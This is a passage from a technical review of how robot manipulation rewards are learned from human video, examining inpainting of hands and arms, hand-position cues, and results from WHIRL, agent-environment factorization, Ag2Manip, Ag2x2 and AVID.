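The evidence against WHIRL's reward comes from one reimplementation by researchers who were proposing a competing method. They describe the failures and show examples, but they don't report what share of frames still contained the robot or how often the reward ranked attempts wrongly. It's also unclear which component failed. If the mask misses part of the arm, the inpainter leaves that part in the frame, and a better inpainter wouldn't help.

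Some of the difficulty also lay outside the reward. In their main experiments, Jonnavittula and colleagues kept the rest of WHIRL's algorithm but replaced its reward with their own, which follows the position of the target object. The success rates they report for WHIRL therefore don't measure how well its original reward works. With the new reward, WHIRL could grasp objects in some pushing and moving trials but still had trouble learning the rest of the task within 100 attempts. Since they consider the new reward more informative, fixing the inpainting alone could not have reproduced the original success rates. The robot, the objects, the search procedure or some undocumented detail must account for part of the gap.

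The reproduction still matters because both groups used the same inpainter, so the original results may have depended on how well it happened to work with one robot in a few kitchens. The weakness in the exploration formula is also present in any implementation of it.

### Moving the kettle instead of the cup

Jonnavittula and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even if the inpainting were perfect. If the person moves a cup and the robot moves the kettle beside it, both videos show something being moved. An action-recognition network is trained to give similar embeddings to different scenes of the same action, so the robot could earn a high reward for moving the wrong object. This tolerance is useful to WHIRL when the two videos differ in speed or in whether a person or a robot acts, but nothing in the objective limits it to those differences.

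Jonnavittula and colleagues did not test this argument directly, because they ran their cluttered-table experiments with the replacement reward. Bahl and colleagues' drawer test offers some evidence against it, since attempts that opened the wrong drawer were in the higher-cost group. But that group also included attempts that left the correct drawer half open, and those may have produced most of the difference. A fair test would score attempts with the wrong object separately and include pairs of objects that stand close together.

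If the objection is right, the fault is different from the hand shortcut. The reward would depend on object motion, as it should, but not on which object moves.

### What newer inpainting can and cannot repair

Lee and colleagues published their inpainter in 2019, and later tools are better. *H2R-Grounder* (2025), a system that turns human videos into robot videos, uses one called Minimax-Remover because it found this tool more reliable at removing robot arms than the older, popular E2FGVI.

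*A Training-Free Framework for Precise Mobile Manipulation of Small Everyday Objects* (Gupta, Sathua and Gupta, 2025) measured a benefit from erasing the robot's gripper from its video. The robot looks for knobs, handles and buttons with a wrist camera that always has the gripper in view. The gripper caused false detections by covering the target, and sometimes even when the target was in plain view. With the gripper removed by ProPainter, a video inpainter from 2023, the robot succeeded in 24 of 28 trials, compared with 20 without inpainting. All four extra successes came from tasks in which an object detector had to find a knob or handle. In the seven trials that relied on a point tracker, the robot succeeded every time with or without inpainting.

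Gupta and colleagues also found that a coarse, hand-made mask of the gripper worked better than a precise one from a segmentation network. A larger mask might have removed some of the leftovers in the WHIRL reproduction, but it would have covered more of the object and left more for the inpainter to fill in.

Their experiment tested detection, not rewards, and inpainting artifacts may affect rewards more. In *Phantom* (2025), a robot policy trained on cleanly inpainted human video succeeded in 84% of sweeping trials, compared with 76% when the inpainting was crude and left visible artifacts. That policy could learn to ignore the artifacts during training. WHIRL's video network can't, because it was trained before being applied to inpainted robot video.

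Gupta and colleagues note that if the gripper hides the object in the first frame, even a video inpainter may not reconstruct it accurately. Their robot therefore starts by moving its end-effector up, down and sideways, which gives the inpainter ten earlier images to use.

WHIRL scores an attempt only after it ends, so it can also copy from later frames, but the scene may have changed by then. Suppose the arm hides a cup at the start, pushes it to the left and withdraws. The later frames show bare table where the cup stood, and an inpainter that copies from them would erase the cup from the start of the video. A robot that kept its arm out of view at the beginning and end of every attempt would at least provide one reliable image of the scene before the attempt and one after it.

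The moment of contact is still difficult for current tools. *DexStitch* (2026), which also uses ProPainter to remove human hands, copies the object's visible pixels back from the original frame because the inpainting alters the region where the hand touches the object. This does not protect the part of the object hidden behind the fingers.

An arm also changes the image outside its outline. *BeyondMasks* (2026), a benchmark for removing objects from video, covers the shadows, reflections and changes in lighting that remain after a tool has filled the mask. A shadow crossing the kitchen counter could earn exploration reward, just as a leftover piece of the arm could.

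Some newer models try to remove these effects too, but they can also remove the change that the reward is meant to detect. *VOID* (2026) trains a model to delete an object together with the physical interactions it caused, using pairs of simulated scenes with and without the object. If such a model worked perfectly on a WHIRL video, it would remove the arm and leave the drawer closed, since no one would have opened it, and every attempt would look like a failure. A reward of this kind needs an inpainter that removes the arm's shadow but keeps the drawer open.

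## Erasing the hand but keeping its position: agent-environment factorization

WHIRL's reward can't guide the robot's approach to an object, so Bahl and colleagues used the path of the human hand for that. Chang and colleagues wanted the reward itself to guide the approach. They argue that erasing the hand discards useful information about how close the person is to acting on an object and what kind of object they are holding. Their method, agent-environment factorization, erases the hand and then adds a simple marker of its position to the image.

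### Splitting a frame into two images

The method turns each video frame $I_t$ into two images. The environment image $I_t^{\text{env}}$ shows the scene with the hand painted out and any object it was holding left in place. The agent image $I_t^{\text{agent}}$ shows the hand alone. A reward can use the environment image with $g(I_t^{\text{agent}})$, where $g$ reduces the agent image to something a hand and a gripper have in common.

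Both images depend on a segmentation mask. For human video, Chang and colleagues used a network built for VISOR, a set of pixel-level labels for the Epic-Kitchens footage. For robots, they fine-tuned a general segmentation network on a few labelled images (only 100 for the Stretch robot), noting that robot end-effectors look distinctive and vary little.

*Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations* (2023) similarly separates the agent from the environment, but without human video. It uses the robot's mask in an additional training objective for reinforcement learning in simulation.

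### How the inpainter borrows from earlier frames

Bahl and colleagues used an inpainter that aligned other frames with the current one and copied the missing pixels across. Chang and colleagues instead adapted a diffusion model, a type of network that produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. Their model, VIDM (Video Inpainting Diffusion Model), starts from one that other researchers had trained to fill holes in single photographs, so it can already produce a plausible stretch of worktop where it has no other information.

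VIDM also receives three earlier frames, about 0.75 seconds apart, with their hand masks. The network processes the four images separately in most of its layers and combines them in attention layers. In an attention layer, each position $p$ in the grid of image features collects information from every position $q$ in all four images:

$$\text{output}_p = \sum_q w_{pq}\,v_q, \qquad w_{pq} = \frac{e^{a_{pq}}}{\sum_{r} e^{a_{pr}}}.$$

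Here $v_q$ is the content at position $q$, and $a_{pq}$ is a learned score for how relevant that content is to position $p$. The largest of these layers uses a 32 × 32 grid for each image, so every position draws on 4,096 candidates. If the hand now covers a drawer handle that was visible 1.5 seconds ago, a high weight on the handle's position in the earlier image brings its appearance into the current one. The network learns which positions to weight highly during training and needs no separate tracking step.

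Training compares the noise $\epsilon$ that was added to a compressed image with the network's estimate of it:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_u, u, c) \rVert_1,$$

where $z_u$ is the noisy image at diffusion step $u$, and $c$ contains the masked current frame, the earlier frames and the masks.

No footage shows the same moment with and without the hand, so Chang and colleagues made their own training examples. They cut hand-shaped holes in kitchen video and trained the network to restore what was there. They made sure real hands never served as the correct answer, presumably because the network would otherwise learn to paint hands back in. The training set had 1.5 million frames.

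To measure the quality of the inpainting, the researchers cut similar holes in 33 clips that contained no hands. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels each time the mean squared pixel error falls tenfold. VIDM scored 32.26 decibels, compared with 28.29 for the single-photograph model it started from, so its error was about 2.5 times smaller. Fine-tuning the single-photograph model on kitchen images left its score almost unchanged, at 28.27, so the improvement came mainly from using earlier frames rather than from training on kitchen images.

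Nobody handles anything in these clips, so the scores provide little evidence about the harder case of an object moving inside a closed hand. The earliest of the three past frames is also only about 2.25 seconds old. If a gripper stays on a handle for longer than that, the network may have no clear view of the handle to copy. Using only past frames avoids one problem described for WHIRL, in which an inpainter copies the final state of the scene into the start of the video. The network could still make the opposite error and copy a closed drawer from an earlier frame after the drawer has begun to open behind the arm.

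### A green dot for the hand or gripper

For the reward, $g$ is very simple. It finds the highest point of the end-effector's mask in the image and draws a green dot there, on top of the environment image. If $M$ is the set of pixels in the mask and $y$ counts rows from the top of the image, the dot goes at

$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\min_{(x,y)\in M} y.$$

The same rule applies to human hands and grippers. In first-person video, the hand usually enters from the bottom of the picture, so its highest point tends to be near the fingertips. But when a hand reaches down into a pan, the highest point may be the wrist, so the dot may mark different parts of a hand and a gripper even when the two are in the same place.

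The dot shows no skin, fingers or metal. It also omits the hand's size, distance from the camera and rotation, and whether the hand is open or closed, although Chang and colleagues name hand pose as a useful signal. Other choices of $g$ could keep more of this information. *Masquerade* (2025), which erases human arms and paints in a robot to train policies, estimates the hand's position, orientation and a matching gripper opening in each frame.

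In the cup example, the dot keeps $\beta$, the weight on a visibly human hand, near zero. But it again allows a nonzero $\alpha$, the weight on end-effector motion, this time by design. The reward can therefore guide a gripper towards the cup before the cup moves. It can also give credit to a gripper that rises without the cup, because the dot rises with the gripper and the method doesn't limit the dot's influence to the approach.

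### Testing the reward with a reacher-grabber

Chang and colleagues trained progress rewards on Epic-Kitchens clips of people opening drawers (348 clips), cupboards (419) and fridges (261).

They then tested the rewards on recordings of a reacher-grabber, a hand-held stick with a claw at the end. They used a head-mounted camera to record 10 trajectories for drawers, 10 for cupboards and 5 for fridges, and computed a Spearman correlation for each trajectory. The table compares three inputs. One, the inpainted-only version, follows the idea behind WHIRL but uses VIDM as the inpainter and a progress reward in place of WHIRL's comparison of whole videos.

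| Input to the reward | Drawer | Cupboard | Fridge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.660 | 0.558 |
| Inpainted image | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Inpainted image with dot | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.614 |

The raw-image reward is still useful on the grabber, which is consistent with HOLD's success in guiding an unfamiliar arm. Removing the end-effector by inpainting adds 0.047 to the overall correlation, and marking its position with a dot adds another 0.009, so removal accounts for more than four fifths of the total improvement.

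The overall score is the average of the three task scores, so each fridge trajectory counts twice as much as a drawer or cupboard trajectory. If all 25 trajectories counted equally, the three overall scores would be about 0.538, 0.592 and 0.602, with successive gains of 0.054 and 0.010.

Inpainting helped much less with fridges (0.011) than with drawers (0.067) or cupboards (0.063). An open fridge door changes a large part of the image, so the reward may depend less on the hand, and the hand also hides less of the change. With five trajectories, the difference could equally be due to chance.

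### How much weight the two gains can bear

The paper gives no standard deviations for these correlations, and the smaller gain could come from a single trajectory. If the dot raised the correlation of one drawer trajectory by 0.11 and left the other nine unchanged, the drawer average would rise by the reported 0.011. For the gain from inpainting to come from one trajectory, that trajectory's correlation would have to rise by 0.67. That is much less likely, so inpainting probably raised the correlation for several trajectories.

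The dot improved the score on all three tasks, but this is weak evidence that it helps. If the dot made no real difference and each comparison were a coin toss, it would still score higher on all three one time in eight.

Rank correlation also gives the dot little room to show a benefit. Suppose a recording has ten frames, and the grabber approaches the drawer in the first four and opens it in the last six. After perfect erasure, the first four frames look the same, so a reward based on the scene can order them only at random. If it orders the last six correctly, the expected sum of squared rank differences is 10, and the average correlation is

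$$1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{10(10^2-1)} \approx 0.94.$$

A reward that carried no information about 40% of the recording would therefore score only 0.06 lower on this measure. But a robot that has to find the handle by trial and error might never reach it without an informative reward in those four frames. So the small gain in the table doesn't prove that the hand's position is unimportant for learning.

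The same calculation suggests that the inpainted reward scores only 0.605 mainly for reasons other than the missing approach, such as flaws in the inpainting, pauses in the human clips, or the difficulty of judging progress from a single image.

We can't tell what share of the appearance gap the method closed without a ceiling to compare it with. The natural ceiling is the score of a reward trained on video of the grabber itself and tested on new grabber trajectories, but the paper does not include this test. If that reward scored 0.65, the full method would have closed about 61% of the distance from the raw-image reward to the ceiling, but only about 14% if it scored 0.95. Testing the raw-image reward on unseen human clips would also have shown how much performance it loses when a grabber replaces the hand.

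The gain of 0.047 also combines two effects, and the table shows only their net result. Inpainting removes the unfamiliar claw and fills in what it was covering, so the score could improve even for a reward that had never depended on the look of a hand. Erasing the claw also removes information about its position, which should lower the score.

The grabber is an easier test than a robot in one respect, because a person held it and wore the camera. The tool could therefore move with human timing, and the view could shift as the person leaned towards the drawer, much as in Epic-Kitchens. A learned reward can use this camera movement to estimate progress, and erasing the hand does not remove it. The test therefore addresses the appearance gap far more than the action gap. Chang and colleagues describe the recordings as demonstrations, so the test also has the usual limitation of rank correlation,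 which is that it does not show how the reward scores failed attempts.

### Learning to open a drawer on a Stretch robot

The researchers also used the drawer rewards to train a real robot, a Stretch placed at a fixed distance from a drawer. The robot chose only how far to extend its arm before closing the gripper. It then pulled the arm back. If the gripper had closed on the handle, the drawer opened.

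Each trial with extension $a$ received the sum of two predicted rewards, one from the image at the attempted grasp and one from the image after the arm had pulled back:

$$R(a) = f(o_{\text{grasp}}) + f(o_{\text{retracted}}).$$

The robot learned by the cross-entropy method, a simple search procedure. In each round it made 20 attempts, and the researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to the extensions of the seven attempts with the highest rewards. The next round drew its extensions from that distribution. The reward with the dot led to higher success rates than the raw-image and inpainted-only rewards. Chang and colleagues present these success rates only as curves over the rounds.

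The dot might have helped the reward rank failed attempts. Suppose three of the first 20 attempts open the drawer. A reward based only on the drawer should rank those three at the top, but it can't guide the choice of the other four, because all 17 misses leave the drawer closed. Four random extensions then enter the average and may pull the next round away from the handle. With the dot, a near miss can score higher than a distant one, because a hand close to the handle appears later in the human clips than a hand far away.

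This result is more relevant to robot learning than the correlations, since the rewards had to guide a real search and score failures. But in this task the robot has almost no way to exploit a reward that follows the end-effector. The arm always pulls back, so the dot ends in roughly the same place whether or not the drawer opens. At the moment of the grasp, the best place for the dot is at the handle, which is also where the grasp works. A reward that ignored the drawer and scored only the distance from dot to handle could therefore train the robot successfully.

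HOLD's puck task would be a harder test, as would any other task in which the robot controls its whole path and could learn to move the dot as a human hand would while missing the object.

### Blacking out the hand instead of inpainting it

Inpainting adds no new facts about the scene, since it uses only what is already in the masked frames. It takes less compute to paint the masked pixels black and let the next network handle the missing region. Chang and colleagues compared the two on perception tasks.

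In the first, an object detector trained on ordinary photographs was used to find the objects people were handling in Epic-Kitchens frames. The table gives average recall, here the share of objects the detector found when allowed 1, 5 or 10 boxes per object type. A box counted if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

| Image given to the detector | 1 box | 5 boxes | 10 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
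| Raw | 0.265 | 0.530 | 0.551 |
| Hand blacked out | 0.266 | 0.474 | 0.495 |
| Hand inpainted by VIDM | 0.317 | 0.521 | 0.543 |
| Raw and inpainted together | 0.334 | 0.681 | 0.735 |

Blacking out the hand made detection worse than leaving it in, except when the detector had only one box, where the two were equal. Inpainting did better than blacking out in every column. Used alone, it clearly beat the raw image only with one box and did slightly worse with five or ten. The large improvement came from running the detector on both the raw and inpainted images and merging the results. This supports keeping the original image alongside the inpainted one, although some of the gain may come from giving the detector a second attempt.

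The detector had never seen black patches in training, which put masking at a disadvantage. The second comparison is closer to reward learning because the networks trained on the edited images. They learned to predict where in a scene a person would interact with something, or which grasps an object allows. Chang and colleagues used 1,000 training images and three training runs. Average precision for regions of interaction was 50.77 with inpainting and 47.50 with masking. Grasp accuracy was 41.00 with inpainting and 35.53 with masking. The standard deviations for grasps were close to 4 points, so that difference is uncertain, but every comparison in this second test favoured inpainting.

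The proposed explanation for inpainting's advantage over masking is that a network given masked images must learn to interpret the holes from its own limited data, whereas an inpainter has already learned to fill them from a very large dataset. Inpainted images also resemble ordinary photographs, so existing networks can use them without retraining.

They did not test blacked-out images as input to a reward, where there is another reason to expect trouble. A black patch cut along the mask keeps the outline of what it covers, so the training images would show the silhouette of a five-fingered hand and the robot's images would show that of a gripper. The reward could depend on that shape much as it could on the original hand. A rectangular patch would hide the outline, but also more of the object.

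### The cost of 13.6 seconds per image

VIDM takes 200 denoising steps and 13.6 seconds to inpaint each image, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge is too slow for real-time use on a robot. The drawer experiment limits the delay by scoring only two images per attempt, so a round of 20 attempts needs about nine minutes of inpainting.

Computing a reward after every step would take far longer. For HOLD's 80,000 steps on the pushing task, inpainting alone would take about 12.6 days if a single copy of the model processed the images one at a time. The human clips also need inpainting, but only once, before the robot starts.

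Faster inpainters make closed-loop use more practical. Gupta and colleagues ran ProPainter while their robot steered towards a knob or button, and limited the inpainter to ten past images to reduce delay.

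## Training the encoder on video without people: Ag2Manip and Ag2x2

Li and colleagues blame the weakness of R3M and VIP on the hand shortcut. They argue that when a person lifts a cup, the model may respond to the hands moving upwards whether or not they are holding the cup. In the invented cup example, they expect $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be large and $\gamma$ to be small.

Ag2Manip tests this diagnosis indirectly, by removing people from the training video and checking whether robots learn better. None of its experiments moves a hand or gripper while the object stays still, or compares the reward for a real grasp with the reward for a missed one. (Verghese and Atkeson's microwave episode, in which VIP rewarded a robot that had missed the handle, came two years later.) The indirect approach is sensible, but Ag2Manip also changes the robot's actions and the shape of the reward, and both changes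 matter a great deal.

### Editing the human video once

Chang and colleagues had to inpaint every robot image that their reward scored. Ag2Manip inpaints only the human video, before training. Li and colleagues used a segmentation network called ODISE to find the person in each frame of Epic-Kitchens, and the video inpainter E2FGVI to fill in the area the person had covered. They then trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, with R3M's time-contrastive loss and its penalty that keeps the embedding compact, but without R3M's written descriptions. Training took 24 hours on one GPU.

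After the hand is removed from the video, the encoder can lower its training loss only by using the changes that remain, such as a drawer sliding out, a pan moving across the hob, or the view shifting as the camera wearer turns.

The paper gives no measure of how cleanly E2FGVI, the older tool in the H2R-Grounder comparison, removed people. If it left a smear that moved with the hand, the training images would still have contained some of the hand's motion.

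### A floating sphere in place of the arm

Ag2Manip first trains a proxy instead of a robot arm. The proxy is a free-floating sphere with a radius of 2 centimetres that moves around a simulated scene. Before training, the grasp detector GraspNet marks the places where a two-fingered gripper could grip an object. The policy controls where the proxy moves until it comes within 10 centimetres of one of these places. The proxy then attaches to the object, and the policy controls the force with which the proxy pushes or pulls it.

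After training, a separate step converts the spherical proxy's path into arm movements. The gripper follows the proxy to the object, turns to match the nearest workable grasp, and then follows the object's motion.

The policy therefore never learns to close fingers on a handle. It also can't close the gripper on empty air and carry on as if the grasp had worked, an error that a reward with a hand shortcut would not penalise.

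The reward compares the current image with a goal image. Let $D_t$ be the distance between their embeddings and $D_0$ the distance at the start. The reward is then

$$R_t = e^{\,k\,(1 - D_t/D_0)} - 1,$$

where $k$ is 4 if the scene is closer to the goal than it was at the start, and 1 otherwise. (The published formula divides by the starting similarity, which is a negative number under the paper's own definition. Taken literally it would punish progress, so the version above has the sign corrected to match the description.)

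The reward is 0 for a state as far from the goal as the start, and about 53.6 at the goal. It is −0.63 for a state twice as far away as the start and never falls below −1, so the policy is penalized only slightly for trying something that doesn't work. The reward for partial progress is also small, at 6.4 halfway to the goal, or 12% of the maximum.

That last property weakens the hand shortcut with any encoder. Suppose an arm reaches its final position without the object, and this covers half of the distance measured by the encoder. A reward proportional to progress would be half of the maximum, but this reward is 12% of the maximum.

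### Ordering the frames of 72 robot trajectories

Li and colleagues tested the encoder by itself on 72 expert trajectories, three for each of 24 tasks from three sets of simulated environments. They ranked the frames of each trajectory by similarity to the goal image and computed the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the true order.

| Encoder | FrankaKitchen | ManiSkill | PartManip | Overall |
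|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.535 | 0.407 | 0.202 | 0.418 |
| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.381 | 0.347 | 0.490 |
| R3M | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.525 | 0.474 |
| VIP | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.386 | 0.401 |
| Ag2Manip | 0.828 | 0.696 | 0.618 | 0.740 |

CLIP and the ResNet50 were not trained on the order of events, yet CLIP did slightly better overall than R3M, and the ResNet50 slightly better than VIP. Time-based training on ordinary human video seems not to have helped the models order robot frames, while similar training on video without people helped a lot. This contrast is the paper's best evidence that people in the footage do harm.

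It is weaker evidence that the encoders follow the hand's movement, because every trajectory is a success and relying on motion doesn't lower the correlation on successful trajectories. The low scores of R3M and VIP fit better with an encoder that represents robot arms, or simulated images in general, poorly.

### Success on 24 simulated tasks

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a policy for each task nine times, using three random seeds and three camera angles, for a total of 216 runs per method. They state that R3M and VIP used the same network architecture and the same Epic-Kitchens data as Ag2Manip, so differences in network size or footage should not explain the results.

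| Method | FrankaKitchen | ManiSkill | PartManip | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 6.7% | 8.3% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| VIP | 12.2% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Ag2Manip without the proxy | 65.6% | 25.0% | 31.5% | 43.5% |
| Ag2Manip without reward shaping | 73.3% | 54.2% | 75.9% | 67.6% |
| Full Ag2Manip | 88.9% | 65.3% | 79.6% | 78.7% |

Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward as program code, succeeded in 18.5% of runs without human feedback. The proxy itself succeeded in 85.7% of runs, so converting its path to a real arm's movements lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points. For example, the proxy stacked cubes in five of nine runs, but the arm collided with things and never stacked them.

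Removing the proxy lowers performance by 35.2 points, more than half of the lead over R3M. Removing the reward shaping lowers it by 11.1 points, with most of the drop on two tasks. The robot turned a switch on or off in all 18 runs with shaping, but in only one of 18 without it.

The results for each task show where the proxy helps. In seven of the 24 tasks, the robot has to close something, such as a microwave or a drawer, or move a kettle. It can probably do all of these by pushing, without grasping anything.

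| Method | Successes in the 7 closing and moving tasks (63 runs) | Successes in the other 17 tasks (153 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 24 | 0 |
| VIP | 26 | 0 |
| Ag2Manip without the proxy | 62 | 32 |
| Full Ag2Manip | 60 | 110 |

Ag2Manip succeeded almost every time on the seven pushing tasks with or without the proxy, so all of the proxy's benefit came from the other tasks, which include opening doors, lifting a kettle and picking up a cube. The proxy therefore mainly solves a control problem, and the comparison between 11.1% and 78.7% is weak evidence about encoders.

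The pushing tasks are more informative. In them, the version without the proxy succeeded in 62 runs and R3M in 24, even though both controlled the robot's own arm. Li and colleagues attribute the overall gap of 32.4 points between these two methods to the visual representation. They may be right, but they don't say whether R3M's policy was also trained on the shaped reward.

Scoring only the scene has a drawback when the task is pressing a button. Neither Ag2Manip nor the proxy ever learned to do it, because a pressed button looks almost the same as an unpressed one. An encoder that could detect a finger on the button would at least have had a visible cue to use.

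### Was an arm visible in the images that were scored?

Removing people from the training video doesn't teach an encoder to ignore a robot arm. The video contains no arms or hands, so the encoder may well treat a gripper as another moving object and record its position. In the cup example, $\beta$ would fall to zero, but $\alpha$ could stay large. What the success rates show about the hand shortcut therefore depends on whether the arm was visible in the images.

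*Ag2Manip* never states this outright. Its introduction describes obscuring both humans and robots, but its account of the method covers only the removal of people. The proxy has no arm that could appear in the images while it trains. The only direct evidence comes from the follow-up paper, *Ag2x2* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which includes a diagram of the training process that labels the starting and goal images as the simulated environment without the robot. Several of the same people worked on both systems, so Ag2Manip probably used images without an arm too. It's less clear what happened in the run without the proxy, where a real arm model was moving through the scene, or in the frame-order test.

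If no arm was visible, it could not affect the reward, so the experiments don't test whether the encoder would ignore it. A simulator can easily leave the arm out and show exactly what is behind it. A robot practising in a real kitchen would need an inpainter to remove the arm from every scored image, with the same leftover traces and delays as in WHIRL and agent-environment factorization.

As in WHIRL, leaving out the arm also removes any guidance during the approach. WHIRL used the path of a human hand to make up for this, while Ag2Manip relies on a large attachment zone, since a sphere attaches to a handle once it comes within 10 centimetres.

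Another run with the same proxy and shaped reward, but an encoder trained on unedited video, would have isolated the encoder's effect. Li and colleagues rejected this as impractical because images that include the agent require an agent with a body. But an encoder trained on video with hands can still score an image that contains no arm. If R3M did nearly as well as Ag2Manip on such images, hiding the arm would account for most of the benefit, and retraining the encoder would add little. Other researchers could try this, since Li, Liu and colleagues offer the simulated environments and the trained encoder for download in *Code Repository for Ag2Manip*.

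### Imitation on a real robot

In the experiment with a real robot arm, Li and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks and trained policies by reward-weighted imitation, much as Ma and colleagues had done with VIP. They then tested each policy in 10 trials per task.

| Encoder | Push a drawer | Close a cabinet | Pick up a bag | Move a basket | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
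| ResNet50 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| CLIP | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| R3M | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| VIP | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Ag2Manip | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 31 |

Ag2Manip succeeded 77.5% of the time without a proxy, compared with 50% for VIP. More than half of the difference came from picking up the bag. The paper doesn't mention inpainting the robot's images in this test, so the arm was probably visible, and the result may be the best evidence that the encoder works when it is. But as in the VIP tests, the policy had little chance to exploit a faulty reward.

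The results also show that the frame-order test is a poor predictor of imitation performance. Among the four older encoders, CLIP had the highest correlation but did worst in imitation, and VIP did the reverse. One test used simulated images and the other used real ones, but a useful measure of reward quality should be less sensitive to that difference.

### Why two hands need their positions back

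Ag2Manip removes all information about hands. Xiong and colleagues argue that this does little harm when one arm does the work, but more when two arms have to coordinate. For example, if a tray has to be lifted from both ends, an image without hands looks the same before the tray moves whether no gripper, one or both are in place. A reward based on that image therefore doesn't change when the robot has one gripper in place and still needs the other.

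Ag2x2 therefore gives the encoder the inpainted image and four numbers, the horizontal and vertical image coordinates of each hand. These coordinates replace Chang and colleagues' green dot. To get them, Xiong and colleagues run a hand-pose detector on the original frame and average 21 points on each hand. The coordinates then pass through a small network into the encoder. If a hand is hidden or out of the frame, a learned placeholder replaces its position. The encoder is larger than Ag2Manip's and trains first on the inpainted images alone, then on images and positions together, with the same time-contrastive loss.

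On the robot's side, two proxies replace the arms, and each attaches to an object within 5 centimetres of a workable grasp. To set the goal, someone now has to supply an image of the finished task and the target positions of both end-effectors in that image.

### Results on 13 two-handed tasks

The researchers tested Ag2x2 only in simulation, on 13 tasks such as lifting a pot, closing scissors and straightening a rope. They ran each method nine times per task, for a total of 117 runs per method. For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand that measures how far the objects are from their goal positions. In a control experiment, they added a reward for moving the end-effectors to their target positions.

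| Reward | Success rate | Success rate with added end-effector reward |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 15.4% | not tested |
| VIP | 26.5% | not tested |
| Ag2Manip | 56.4% | 53.8% |
| Ag2x2 without hand positions | 59.0% | 57.3% |
| Hand-written object distance | 63.2% | not tested |
| Ag2x2 | 73.5% | 69.2% |

Xiong and colleagues report a success rate of 57.3% for the main run without hand positions, a drop of 16.2 points. But the counts for individual tasks add up to 69 successes out of 117, or 59.0%, a drop of 14.5 points. The reported average exactly matches the counts in the control experiment, so it may be a copying error. With either figure, Ag2x2 without hand positions did about as well as Ag2Manip, which suggests that the larger network contributed little.

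Using hand positions improved ten tasks, left two unchanged and made one slightly worse. If hand positions made no difference, the chance of at least ten of the eleven changes being improvements would be about 0.6%. This evidence is much stronger than Chang and colleagues had for the green dot. However, all the runs of a method may share a single trained encoder, in which case some of the difference could come from chance variation in training that encoder.

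The control experiment tested whether Ag2x2 benefits simply from having the end-effectors' target positions in its goal. Adding an explicit reward for reaching those positions helped none of the three methods, and Ag2x2 still led the version without hand positions by 11.9 points. Knowing the target positions was apparently not enough, and the encoder also had to learn from human video how hand positions relate to the state of the task.

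The hand-written reward depends on the objects' true positions and not on the end-effectors. In the cup example it would have $\gamma = 1$ and both other weights at zero. It still did worse than Ag2x2 overall, and it failed in all nine runs at putting a cube into a drawer, where Ag2x2 succeeded in five. So a reward without the hand shortcut can still be a poor guide for a robot that has to find the solution by trial and error.

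The correlation with frame order again failed to reflect the difference, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.516 with hand positions and 0.514 without them. On pressing buttons it was −0.185, although Ag2x2 succeeded in every run, because the buttons change colour suddenly and the embedding changes abruptly with them. Ag2Manip also pressed these buttons every time, which supports the view that it failed on the earlier button because there was no visible change. Unlike the 72-trajectory test, these correlations don't compare encoders on the same trajectories, because they come from each method's own successful runs.

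The results for VIP may also help to fill the gap in the Ag2Manip experiments. With a single arm, VIP had never succeeded at a task that needed a grasp. In Ag2x2's two-arm tests, it lifted a pot in seven of nine runs and a tray in five. The paper doesn't specify how the VIP policy acted, but these successes suggest that it used the self-attaching proxies. If so, VIP and Ag2Manip differed mainly in the encoder, which would account for most of the 30-point difference between them. If the images also showed no arm, VIP must have done worse because it learned too little about objects from training on hands, since there was no visible gripper to interfere.

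### What the hand positions could bring back

Ag2x2 removes the hand's appearance but makes the reward depend on end-effector position again, as the green dot did. If the two proxies moved to their target positions without the objects, part of the distance to the goal would still shrink. The experiments don't measure how much reward this would produce. The exponential shaping should keep that reward small, and the self-attaching proxies make it less likely that the objects are left behind.

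Xiong and colleagues mostly describe other kinds of failure. In the task of closing a door inwards, one hand often shut the door before the other was in position. In the rope-straightening task, one hand reached its target and the other narrowly missed.

Putting a cube into a microwave was the only task on which Ag2x2 succeeded in fewer than half of its runs. It succeeded in two of nine, while a version without hand positions succeeded in three, and R3M and VIP in four each. The researchers attribute this to the moving container, which dominates the image, so its movement affects the reward more than the small cube or the hands do.

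## Replacing the hand with a robot image: AVID and Phantom

Ag2Manip's encoder was trained on video that showed neither hands nor robot arms, so its response to a visible arm is hard to predict. An alternative is to replace the person in the footage with a robot. The reward is then trained on the kind of image it will later score, and there is no need to erase the arm while the robot practises.

In the cup example, this edit corrects the low score for a real lift but can raise the score for an empty one. Suppose the weights are $\alpha = 0.2$ on end-effector motion, $\beta = 0.5$ on a visible human hand and $\gamma = 0.3$ on the cup. With unedited video, a gripper that lifts the cup scores 0.5 and one that rises empty scores 0.2. If a gripper is drawn over the hand in every training frame, and the network divides its weights as before, the weight of 0.5 applies to a visible gripper, which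 the robot always has. The real lift then scores 1, as it should, but the empty one scores 0.7. In general, the empty lift's score rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \beta$, while the difference between the two trials stays at $\gamma$.

### AVID: translating human frames into robot frames

Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019), in *AVID*, taught a Sawyer robot arm two household tasks with rewards computed from translated human video. They used CycleGAN, a method that learns to convert one kind of image into another without matched pairs. It trains a network $G$ that turns human images into robot images and a network $F$ that does the reverse. Two further networks, the discriminators $D_Y$ and $D_X$, try to tell translated images from real ones. The full loss is

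$$L = L_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) + L_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_X) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - F(G(x))\rVert_1 + \lVert y - G(F(y))\rVert_1\big],$$

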